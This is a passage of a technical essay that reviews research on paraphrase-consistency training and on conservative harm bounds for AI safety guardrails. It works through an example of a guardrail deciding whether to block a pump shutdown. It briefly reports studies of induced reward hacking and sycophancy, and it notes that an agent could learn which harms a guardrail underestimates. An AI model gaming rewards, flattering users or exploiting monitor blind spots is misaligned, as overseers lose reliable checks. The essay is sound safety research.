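Consistency training failed in an extreme way in a medical model that answers yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) describes an image for which the model answered a confident "yes" to "Is there pleural effusion?" and a slight "no" to "Is pleural fluid present?" Both questions ask about fluid around the lungs, so the disagreement looks like estimator error. When the researchers trained the model only to match its answers across paraphrases, it learned to say "yes" to every question about every image. The differences between paraphrases almost vanished, but accuracy fell to chance.

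Sadanandan and Behzadan prevented this by adding a term to the loss that rewards correct answers. On 158 questions, the flip rate fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. On a second dataset, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. Pres and colleagues also warn against training for consistency alone, and recommend combining it with an ordinary training objective or limiting how far the model can drift. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains on difficult paraphrases with the correct answers as targets. It counts a question as correct only if the model answers every paraphrase correctly, so a model can't do well by repeating one answer.

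Correct answers solve the problem for X-rays, but the labels for harm queries depend on how the labeller reads the query. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the best single estimate for a group of similar queries is the share labelled "yes". If half the labellers count only injuries and half count any material loss, that share is 0.11 for the pump, and the trained estimate still reflects both readings. The share is 0.01 if the labelling instructions mention only injuries, in which case the labels hide the ambiguity, as the median could.

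Without labels, consistency training tends to preserve whatever is already stable. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave open models one of four faults, then applied seven consistency methods. Training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring instead of doing the task. The most effective method cut it by an average of 55 percentage points. But sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, fell in only 25% of 174 runs. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking takes many forms and breaks down under small changes, while sycophancy is a simple habit that survives them.

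By that logic, the narrow estimator is in the same position as the sycophantic models. It counts only injury as harm, whatever the wording, so a consistency loss has nothing to correct. The comparison is limited because the researchers induced the faults, and sycophancy barely changed on average in models already trained on human feedback. They also found that fine-tuning a model on its own answers without selecting for consistency reduced reward hacking too, so agreement between answers may not be what removed the fault.

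### How to tell which outcome occurred

A tester can distinguish the possible results by asking clarified queries after training. The table shows three estimators that all have zero spread on the original wordings.

| Result of training | Four paraphrases | Physical injury specified | Material loss specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the ambiguity | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Hides the ambiguity | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
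| Ignores clarification | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The third result is a risk whenever the training set contains rewordings that change the meaning. If an estimator has learned to treat "cause harm" and "injure anyone" as the same question, clarifying which one is meant can no longer improve its estimate. Including clarified queries in the training set, each with its own target, should help prevent this.

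The other useful measurement is calibration on ambiguous queries, provided that the tester judges each query by the meaning its asker intended. If both meanings are equally common, harm will occur 11 times as often as an estimate of 0.01 predicts. If the tester instead counts only injuries, the estimator that hides the ambiguity will look perfectly calibrated. The calibration errors for guard models can't be used to tell whether training removes error or hides ambiguity, because they combine clear and ambiguous responses and rely on one set of labels.

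Clarified queries could also supply the target. The operator would ask the estimator about injury and about material loss, then average the two answers using chosen weights. For the switching estimator, this gives 0.11 even if three of the four wordings lead it to the same reading. Any error in the clarified estimates would carry over to the target, and the operator would need a list of readings. *RoParQ* (2025) suggests a check that takes less work. It trains a model to restate each question in its own words, write a paraphrase, and verify that it would choose the same answer. If the restatement of the pump query mentioned only injuries, the operator could see which reading the estimator had used.

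### Penalizing only unexplained sensitivity

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose a loss that tolerates some variation. They count a rewording as semantics-preserving if it leaves the probabilities of the possible interpretations nearly unchanged, which is close to the definition of a strict paraphrase. A model's sensitivity, *S*, is the average divergence between its answer distribution for the original query and its distributions for the rewordings. Their score subtracts a multiple of the entropy, *H*, of the original answer:

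score = *S* − *λH*.

Training penalizes the score only when it is positive, which means the answers vary more than the model's stated uncertainty justifies. The model can lower the penalty by giving more consistent answers or by stating greater uncertainty.

The paper reports results for three tasks. On question answering, accuracy under altered wording rose from 61.8% to 73.1%, and calibration error fell from 0.142 to 0.058. These gains are hard to assess because the paper doesn't name the model or the benchmarks. The proof that the score limits worst-case risk is also faulty, because it replaces the largest sensitivity in an upper bound with the average, which is smaller. The full training loss also includes an ordinary consistency term, which penalizes all sensitivity, whether or not the model expresses doubt. Removing that term lowered accuracy under altered wording to 68.1%.

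The score works poorly on the pump query. With *λ* = 1, the recommended value, and Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the measures the paper defines, the switching estimator has a sensitivity of 0.059 bits on wording 1. Its answer, 0.01, has an entropy of 0.081 bits, so there is no penalty. On wording 3 the entropy is 0.741 bits, which allows even more sensitivity without a penalty. Entropy also includes chance in the world, so the score can fail to penalize variation that has nothing to do with doubt about the question. Kullback–Leibler divergence would penalize wording 1.

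The score also misses an estimator that always uses one reading. Hiremath and Hiremath call this ambiguity collapse and acknowledge that it shows low sensitivity and low entropy. To detect it, they suggest separately measuring ambiguity by how much the model's answers vary when the query is repeated or paraphrased. But the narrow estimator gives 0.01 every time, so it would score low on this measure too. A tester would need evidence from outside the model, such as a list of readings or answers from people who understood the query differently.

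### Training with representations of ambiguity

Another approach is to look for signs of ambiguity inside the model. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) paired ambiguous sentences with clarified versions. For example, "John and Anna are married" could become "John and Anna are married to each other" or "John and Anna are both married". For each of four types of ambiguity, they averaged the difference in the model's internal activations across many such pairs to get a direction. Shifting the activations along these directions made the model more or less likely to call a sentence ambiguous.

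The fine-tuning method DART rewards correct answers and penalizes changes to the activations outside the span of these directions. The penalty is stronger on questions the model already answers well. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA, where confidence means the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The control with random directions shows how much the results depend on the directions being related to ambiguity.

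| Method | Calibration error | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.543 | 0.554 |
| Shifting activations without training | 0.458 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.614 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.596 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about 92% of the total fall in calibration error. Adding the ambiguity directions reduced the error further, while adding random directions did not, but the ambiguity directions also lowered the F1 score somewhat. The training data may matter as much as the directions. When a question had several interpretations, Nikas and colleagues trained on one answer for each and weighted the answers equally, which is close to what one would do under the mixture view. Ordinary fine-tuning used the same data, which might explain part of its large effect.

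They caution that the directions may not represent ambiguity specifically, and they did not separate it from difficulty or general uncertainty. They also left out vagueness, so it is not obvious how the method would handle a blister that may or may not count as an injury. To adapt the method to harm queries, a developer would need pairs such as "cause harm" and "cause physical injury", and need to check that the resulting direction responds to the missing definition and not just to dangerous subjects.

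## Whether the spread across wordings can support a conservative harm bound

An operator who can't train wording sensitivity away could have the guardrail act on the highest estimate across several wordings. That estimate would not be a reliable harm bound, meaning a number that the true probability of harm exceeds only with a stated small probability. Bengio and colleagues prove a similar bound in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, but they take the maximum across theories about the world, and different wordings are a poor substitute for different theories.

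### The highest estimate among credible theories

They explain the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The committee's average harm probability may be too low if that member is in the minority. The highest probability any member gives can't be too low, because it is at least as high as the right member's.

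Real theories are not equally plausible, so the bound uses only the credible ones. Rank the theories by posterior probability, with the most probable first. The theory in place *n* is credible if

*P*(*n*) ≥ *α* × (*P*(1) + *P*(2) + … + *P*(*n*)),

where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses. A smaller *α* admits more theories, which can raise the bound but never lower it. The table applies the rule to five invented theories about the pump, all of which take harm to mean physical injury. Their weighted average is 0.01, the usual figure for reading A.

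| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of injury | Credible if *α* is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.158 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.010 |

With *α* at 0.1, the first three theories are credible and the bound is 0.01. With *α* at 0.02, the fourth is also credible and the bound is 0.05. With *α* below 0.01, all five are credible, the bound is 0.40, and the guardrail blocks the shutdown.

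Proposition 4.5 in the paper guarantees the bound if *α* is small enough. Let *δ* be the acceptable probability that the bound fails. If *α* is less than *δ* times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true probability of harm does not exceed the bound at any time or for any action. The proof uses the fact that, when the data come from the true theory, 1 divided by that theory's posterior does not rise on average. The chance that this quantity ever reaches 1/*δ* times its starting value is therefore at most *δ*. So the true theory's posterior probably never falls below *δ* times its prior, which is enough to keep the theory in the credible set.

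This protection can push the bound far above the average estimate. If the five pump theories started out equally likely, the true one had a prior of 0.2, and keeping the chance of failure below 5% requires *α* to be below 0.01. The bound is then 0.40, although the average estimate is 0.01. The operator also can't check that *α* is small enough without knowing the true theory's prior. If that prior is zero, the guarantee doesn't hold. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and an estimator with only two theories, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. The posterior never settles, and each theory's probability comes arbitrarily close to 1 again and again.

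### The exploding bandit

They tested the bound on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. Each of 10,000 episodes had ten arms and up to 25 turns. Each arm had a known subset of ten possible features. A hidden list specified which features added to the reward, and an arm's average reward was the number of its features on that list. If a single reward exceeded a fixed limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so the arms with the highest average rewards were also the most dangerous. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists counted as a theory, and the agent initially treated them as equally likely.

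Each guardrail rejected an arm if its estimated probability of an explosion was above a threshold. The "cheating" guardrail used the true theory. Its agents almost never died when the threshold was strict, but many died when it was 0.1, because an agent that takes 25 actions with a 10% risk each has a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Another guardrail used the posterior average. None of its agents died at strict thresholds, but at looser ones they died often and generally earned less than agents under the cheating guardrail.

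The credible-set guardrail's results depended heavily on *α*. With *α* near 0, it rejected almost every arm, so there were few deaths and little reward, even at looser thresholds. With *α* near 1, it rejected few arms and deaths were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed similarly to the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

Those in-between values probably had no guarantee. Each list had a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees that the bound holds with probability at least 1 − 1,024*α*, which is below zero once *α* exceeds about 0.001. A 95% guarantee would need *α* to be below 0.00005. At larger values of *α*, the bound held much more often than the theorem guarantees, but less dangerous actions kept the overall rate up. For actions with a true 50% risk of explosion, the bound was usually too low when *α* was large.

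The credible set is also hard to compute. Bengio and colleagues expect it to be much harder to approximate than the posterior, and a guardrail would have to search for a cautious theory each time it checked an action. Rewording a query is far easier, which is why the spread across wordings is an attractive substitute.

### The highest estimate among wordings

In the pump example, the maximum estimate over the four wordings is 0.21 for the switching estimator, 0.11 for the steady one and 0.21 for the scattered one. With a threshold of 0.15, the guardrail blocks the shutdown under the switching and scattered estimators and allows it under the steady one. The steady estimator gives the right answer to every wording but produces the least cautious bound, so an operator who replaced the scattered estimator with this better one would make the guardrail more permissive.

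The bound over theories works because the true theory is probably in the set, and a theory stays credible by predicting the data well. The four wordings are on the list because the tester thought of them, so there is no comparable reason to expect that any of them leads to the right answer.

The proposal works best with the switching estimator. The estimator's maximum, 0.21, is the correct estimate for the more dangerous reading, material loss, and an average would have hidden it. But this works only if at least one wording leads the estimator to that reading. Suppose each wording does so independently, with a probability equal to the reading's weight. The chance that four wordings all miss it is then 6% if the weight is 0.5 and 81% if the weight is 0.05. At a weight of 0.05, the tester would need 59 wordings for a 95% chance of finding the reading.

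### More wordings, higher bound

Suppose an estimator's estimates are independent and normally distributed around the true value of 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.04. On average, the highest of four estimates will be about 1.0 standard deviation above the true value, and the highest of 100 will be about 2.5 above.

| Number of wordings | Average highest estimate | Chance that the guardrail blocks |
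|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.15 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.17 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.21 | over 99.9% |

The town, the pump and the risk are the same in every row. A good bound should tighten as evidence accumulates, as a confidence limit on the mean does. If the mean estimate were 0.11, its 95% upper limit would be 0.143 with four wordings and 0.117 with 100, and the guardrail would allow the shutdown in both cases.

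A maximum that grows with the number of wordings makes sense when the wording itself changes the risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment that took 309 test requests, with 25 ordinary rewrites of each, and measured how likely a model was to give a harmful response to each version. A user who happens to send the worst version is more likely to get a harmful response. The risk also grows with use, since more queries give more chances of a bad one. The main method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used at most 1,000 test queries to predict the worst of up to 90,000 later ones, and 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten. This reasoning doesn't apply to the pump, because rewording a question about it doesn't change the harm it can cause.

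### Errors that every wording shares

Each estimate for a set of strict paraphrases can be written as

*q*(*w*) = *m* + *b* + *e*(*w*),

where *m* is the ideal answer, *b* is an error common to all the wordings, and *e*(*w*) is the rest of the error for wording *w*. If *b* is negative, the maximum is high enough only when the largest *e*(*w*) makes up for it. The spread depends entirely on *e*(*w*), so it gives no information about *b*.

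A low estimator might correctly put the probability of injury at 0.01 but put the probability of material loss at 0.05 instead of 0.21. If it averages the two readings correctly, it gives 0.03 for all four wordings. The spread is then 0, the maximum is 0.03, and the guardrail allows the shutdown. The guardrail would also allow it if the true probability of material loss were 0.90 and the estimator still gave 0.05.

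*Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) reports an error of this kind in a real language model. The model put nearly all its probability on one state, while a reference calculation put most of the probability on another. The prompt mentioned normal funding and elevated volatility, which both pointed to the model's choice. The reference calculation combined all five pieces of evidence with the prior. A paraphrase would have kept both misleading cues, so the model would probably have made the same mistake.

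Consistency training can hide an error by spreading it to every wording. When the switching estimator treats only one of the four wordings as a question about material loss, the maximum estimate is still 0.21, so the guardrail blocks the shutdown. Training towards the median removes that estimate, and the guardrail then allows the shutdown.

The guard models that Pinneri and Louizos trained towards the mean score flipped their verdicts between wordings less often but became less accurate. A safety margin based on those flips would have shrunk as accuracy fell.

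### Average sensitivity in an upper bound

Hiremath and Hiremath tried to derive a bound from sensitivity to wording, and one step of their proof shows why an average can't do the job of a maximum. They define a model's risk as the probability, by its own estimate, that its most likely answer is wrong. For the pump the most likely answer is "no", so the risk equals the harm estimate. Their inequality 10 limits the worst risk across all rewordings:

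worst risk ≤ *R* + *L* × (largest *D*) − *ψ*(*H*) + *κ*.

*R* is the risk for the original wording, and *D* measures how far the answer distribution moves when the wording changes. *L* converts that movement into risk, *ψ*(*H*) is a deduction that grows with the entropy *H*, and *κ* corrects for a model that ignores some readings. Inequality 11 replaces the largest *D* with the average, *S*:

worst risk ≤ *R* + *L* × (*S* − *λH*) + *κ*.

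An upper bound remains valid if a larger quantity replaces one of its terms. Here the average replaces the maximum, and because the average is never larger, the bound can be too low. The resulting bound is tighter, not looser as stated in the proof, and the argument does not support it.

Suppose a query specifies physical injury, the right answer is 0.01, and there is no ambiguity, so *κ* is 0. An estimator gives 0.01 for the original and for 99 of 100 rewordings, but 0.21 for the last one. If *D* is the difference between the estimates for the original and a rewording, *L* is 1. The largest *D* is 0.20 and the average is 0.002. Without the entropy terms, the bound that uses the largest *D* is 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21, which equals the worst risk, while the bound that uses the average is 0.012. With *λ* = 1, inequality 11 also subtracts the entropy, 0.056, giving −0.044, which is impossible for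 an upper bound on a probability.

The entropy terms also have problems. The theorem assumes that *λH* is at least *ψ*(*H*), but the proof uses the inequality in the opposite direction. The proof of inequality 10 adds and subtracts *ψ*(*H*), which changes nothing, but later wrongly drops the added term.

For yes-or-no questions, the simpler bound with the largest *D* and no entropy terms holds, but a tester sees only the largest change among the wordings tried. If one wording in 100 is bad, a tester who tries four at random will miss it 96% of the time. The risk is also the model's own estimate of its chance of being wrong, so the low estimator has a worst risk of 0.03 however likely harm really is.

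### A bound over explicit readings

A better approach is to list the plausible readings, ask about each one separately, and take the highest answer after adding a margin for error:

bound = max over *z* of [*q*(*z*) + *g*(*z*)].

Here *q*(*z*) is the estimate for a query that specifies reading *z*, and *g*(*z*) is the error margin for such queries. The table compares this bound, without the margin, with the maximum over wordings, assuming that the narrow estimator gives correct estimates when the query describes material loss without using the word "harm".

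| Estimator | Highest across wordings | Injury specified | Material loss specified | Highest across readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Steady | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Narrow | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Low | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first three estimators now get the same bound, so the steady estimator is no longer penalized for being consistent, and the narrow one no longer benefits from ignoring a reading. The low estimator still passes, and catching it requires a margin. The scattered estimator would also need a margin, because its answers vary even when the query specifies injury.

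The bound of Bengio and colleagues already behaves like this if the theories disagree about what harm means, since the paper assumes that the posterior encodes such ambiguity. In the simplest case, each reading has one pump theory with a posterior of 0.5. Both theories are credible for any *α* up to 0.5, and the bound is 0.21. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about theories that differ only over whether harm means actual harm or recorded harm. As *α* approaches 0, the probability that the credible set contains both theories approaches 1, as long as the records stay accurate. An AI system could therefore avoid tampering with the records before it had seen any tampering.

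Explicit lists are practical for at least some guardrails. *PL-Guard* (2026) has a language model translate a written policy into separate conditions and the rules that connect them, which it needs to do only once. A second model then gives each condition a probability. For the pump, the conditions might be "someone is injured" and "someone loses goods or income". If the list left out lost trade, a person reading it could notice, which would be much harder with a single score.

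### Measuring the error margin

The margin has to come from comparing estimates with known answers, because only that comparison can detect an error that all wordings share. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) do this in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* for guardrails that answer "block" or "allow". Such a guardrail is a general-purpose model with written instructions, and different instructions give different error rates. The researchers generate candidate instructions from training data and test each candidate on labelled cases not used to write it. They then calculate an upper confidence limit on the share of attacks each candidate misses. They discard every candidate whose limit is above the target and choose, from the rest, the one that lets through the most harmless requests. If no candidate passes, they select none.

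The number of wordings matters here too, but the procedure allows for it exactly. If a candidate misses none of 100 test attacks and was the only one tried, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 3.0%. If it was one of 100 candidates, the limit is 7.3%, because trying many candidates makes a lucky result more likely. With no misses in 1,000 test attacks, the limit for one of 100 candidates would be 0.8%. This bound tightens as test attacks are added, unlike a maximum over wordings, which can only rise as wordings are added.

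Jawad and colleagues tested their certified instructions on four datasets covering prompt injection and leaks of confidential information. The instructions consistently met the target on new test cases, and they let through more harmless requests when the target was less strict. A second procedure rewrites instructions in response to earlier test results. It reveals only limited information about the test set each time, so that the rewriting can't exploit the set's peculiarities.

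The same calculation can supply a margin for harm estimates without the operator rewording the question. Suppose the low estimator, when asked about material loss, gave an estimate of about 0.05 for each of 200 past actions, and 42 of them led to material loss. The observed rate is 0.21, with a 95% upper limit of about 0.26. The margin is the upper limit minus the estimate, or about 0.21, and with this margin the guardrail blocks the shutdown.

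Such a margin applies only to cases like those used to set it. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives a certificate for a safety judge. The certificate holds as long as the supervised model's weights, decoding method, system prompt and mix of prompts stay the same. An agent that learns which actions' harm the estimator underestimates would change that mix. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with how to correct conservatively for the estimator's errors.

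Rare harms are a more serious limitation because they take far more trials to test. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), the number of trials needed grows in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the rate of harm. At a rate of 1 in 100, it takes 299 trials without harm to keep the chance of a false certification below 5%. At 1 in a million, it would take about 3 million. An operator can therefore measure a margin for lost trade by running trials, but not a margin for a catastrophe.

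For such harms, the margin would have to come from cases with a known correct probability, like the simulated ones Dixon used, or from theory. In *Safety from Honesty*, Bengio and colleagues use theory to argue that if an estimate is within *d* of the correct posterior, a guardrail can safely act on it by lowering its threshold by *d*. With *d* = 0.05, the pump's threshold would fall from 0.15 to 0.10, and even the steady estimator's 0.11 would block the shutdown. Bengio and colleagues expect *d* to shrink with more computation but leave measuring it to future work.

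### Lower and upper probabilities

The statistician Peter Walley developed a general theory of probability ranges in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). He argued that someone with weak evidence may reasonably have a lower and an upper probability for an event and no exact figure in between. The lower probability is the most the person would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens. The upper probability is the least they would accept for selling one. If the prices are coherent, they are the lowest and highest probabilities of the event across some set of ordinary probability distributions.

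For the pump, Walley's bettor would buy at $0.01, sell at $0.21 and decline to trade at prices in between, so nobody could make a Dutch book against them. The switching estimator faced a sure loss because it bought at $0.21 and sold at $0.01. Walley's bettor would also quote the same pair of prices for all four wordings. A range can therefore express doubt about the question within each answer, without any variation between answers.

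Lower and upper probabilities describe a single event, but injury and material loss are different events, so the comparison has to use one event, such as harm in the sense the asker meant. If the material-loss reading has weight *v*, the probability of that event is 0.01 + 0.20*v*, and complete uncertainty about *v* gives the full range from 0.01 to 0.21. An operator willing to say only that each reading has a weight of at least 0.25 would get a range of 0.06 to 0.16, which is just enough to block the shutdown. The credible set in the Bayesian bound comes from a single prior, so it assumes more about the weights than this operator is willing to say. In Walley's approach, the estimator would start with a set of priors and update all of them.

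### Who decides which readings are plausible

Taking a maximum makes the list of readings matter more than their weights. If someone adds the reading "anyone is inconvenienced", with a harm probability of 0.95, the guardrail will block the shutdown and almost everything else. If someone removes material loss, the bound falls to 0.01. A rule like the one for credible theories could exclude far-fetched readings, but somebody would have to choose the weights and *α*. With weights of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, an *α* of 0.1 would exclude the third reading.

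Since Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm to people, the town should arguably decide whether lost trade counts as harm, preferably before the agent proposes anything. The agent's developer has an interest in keeping the list of harms short, and the bakery in making it long. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) argues that neither installing a guardrail nor appointing someone to oversee it discharges responsibility for the rules it enforces.

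An operator who can put a cost on each kind of harm may not need to choose between readings of "harm", because the expected loss can be calculated without depending on what the word means. Suppose an injury would cost $1,000 and lost trade $50. The shutdown's expected loss is then 0.01 × $1,000 + 0.21 × $50 = $20.50, which is more than the $15 cost of blocking it. Either kind of harm alone would give an expected loss below $15, and the operator would allow the shutdown.

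### What overcaution costs

When a single cost covers every kind of harm, the highest reading is only one basis for a decision. With the earlier costs of $15 for blocking and $100 for harm, allowing the shutdown has an expected loss of $1 on reading A and $21 on reading B. An operator who wants to limit the worst expected loss will block it, since $15 is less than $21. An operator who wants to limit regret, the extra loss compared with the best choice for the correct reading, will allow it, because the regret is at most $6 for allowing and could be $14 for blocking. If the readings are equally plausible, blocking costs an average of $4 more than allowing.

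Blocking can also cause harm. Suppose the shutdown is for a repair, and without it the pump has a 60% chance of failing tomorrow and causing material loss. A guardrail that blocks the shutdown because of a 21% risk makes the loss more likely. In *Safety from Honesty*, Bengio and colleagues assume that doing nothing is the conservative option and say that other cases need a separate analysis. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* makes the related point that withholding harmless information can prevent people from recognizing a danger or correcting a faulty policy.

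More data may not eliminate overcaution. Bengio and colleagues warn that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour to the agent, but they leave open how to limit how much excessive caution reduces the agent's usefulness. Adding readings and margins makes overcaution worse, because each can only raise the bound.

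### Spread as a trigger for human review

A large spread across wordings can still be used to flag estimates for review before anyone relies on them. This only requires that estimates with a large spread tend to be less accurate, whereas a bound requires the spread to be at least as large as the error, which can't be guaranteed when the wordings share errors. If the wordings are strict paraphrases, a large spread also proves that at least one of the estimates is wrong, because they should all be the same.

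Hiremath and Hiremath propose an abstention rule of this type, in which the model declines to answer if its sensitivity exceeds its entropy by more than a set amount. They compared it on question answering with a rule that uses entropy alone. When each rule let the model answer 80% of the questions, 85.2% of the answers were correct with their rule and 82.1% with the entropy rule. At 70%, the figures were 89.1% and 84.3%. Their formal guarantee fails because it relies on inequality 11, which is faulty. The only support for the rule is therefore these results, which come from an unnamed model and benchmark. However, a rule that only ranks cases for review doesn't depend on that inequality.

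A large spread can stop an action that the guardrail would otherwise allow, but a small spread should never be a reason to allow one. For the pump, the operator might ask for review whenever the estimates from different wordings fall on both sides of 0.15. The switching and scattered estimators would trigger a review, and the steady one would not. The narrow and low estimators would not trigger one either, so the operator also needs the bound over readings.

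The number of wordings must stay fixed, because adding wordings also widens the spread. With the errors assumed earlier, the average gap between the highest and lowest estimates is 0.08 for four wordings and 0.20 for 100. Consistency training can stop the trigger from firing without correcting the estimates, so the operator should set the trigger again after training, using kinds of paraphrase that the training left out. A simple check is to apply the trigger to past actions with known outcomes. If the estimates it flags are no less accurate than the rest, reviewing them because of the flag wastes the reviewers' time.

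A reviewer who sees only the estimates 0.02, 0.07, 0.14 and 0.21 learns that the estimator is unreliable but gets little help with the decision. With separate estimates for injury and material loss, the reviewer could ask whether the town cares about the bakery's trade and whether 0.21 is a believable estimate for losing it.
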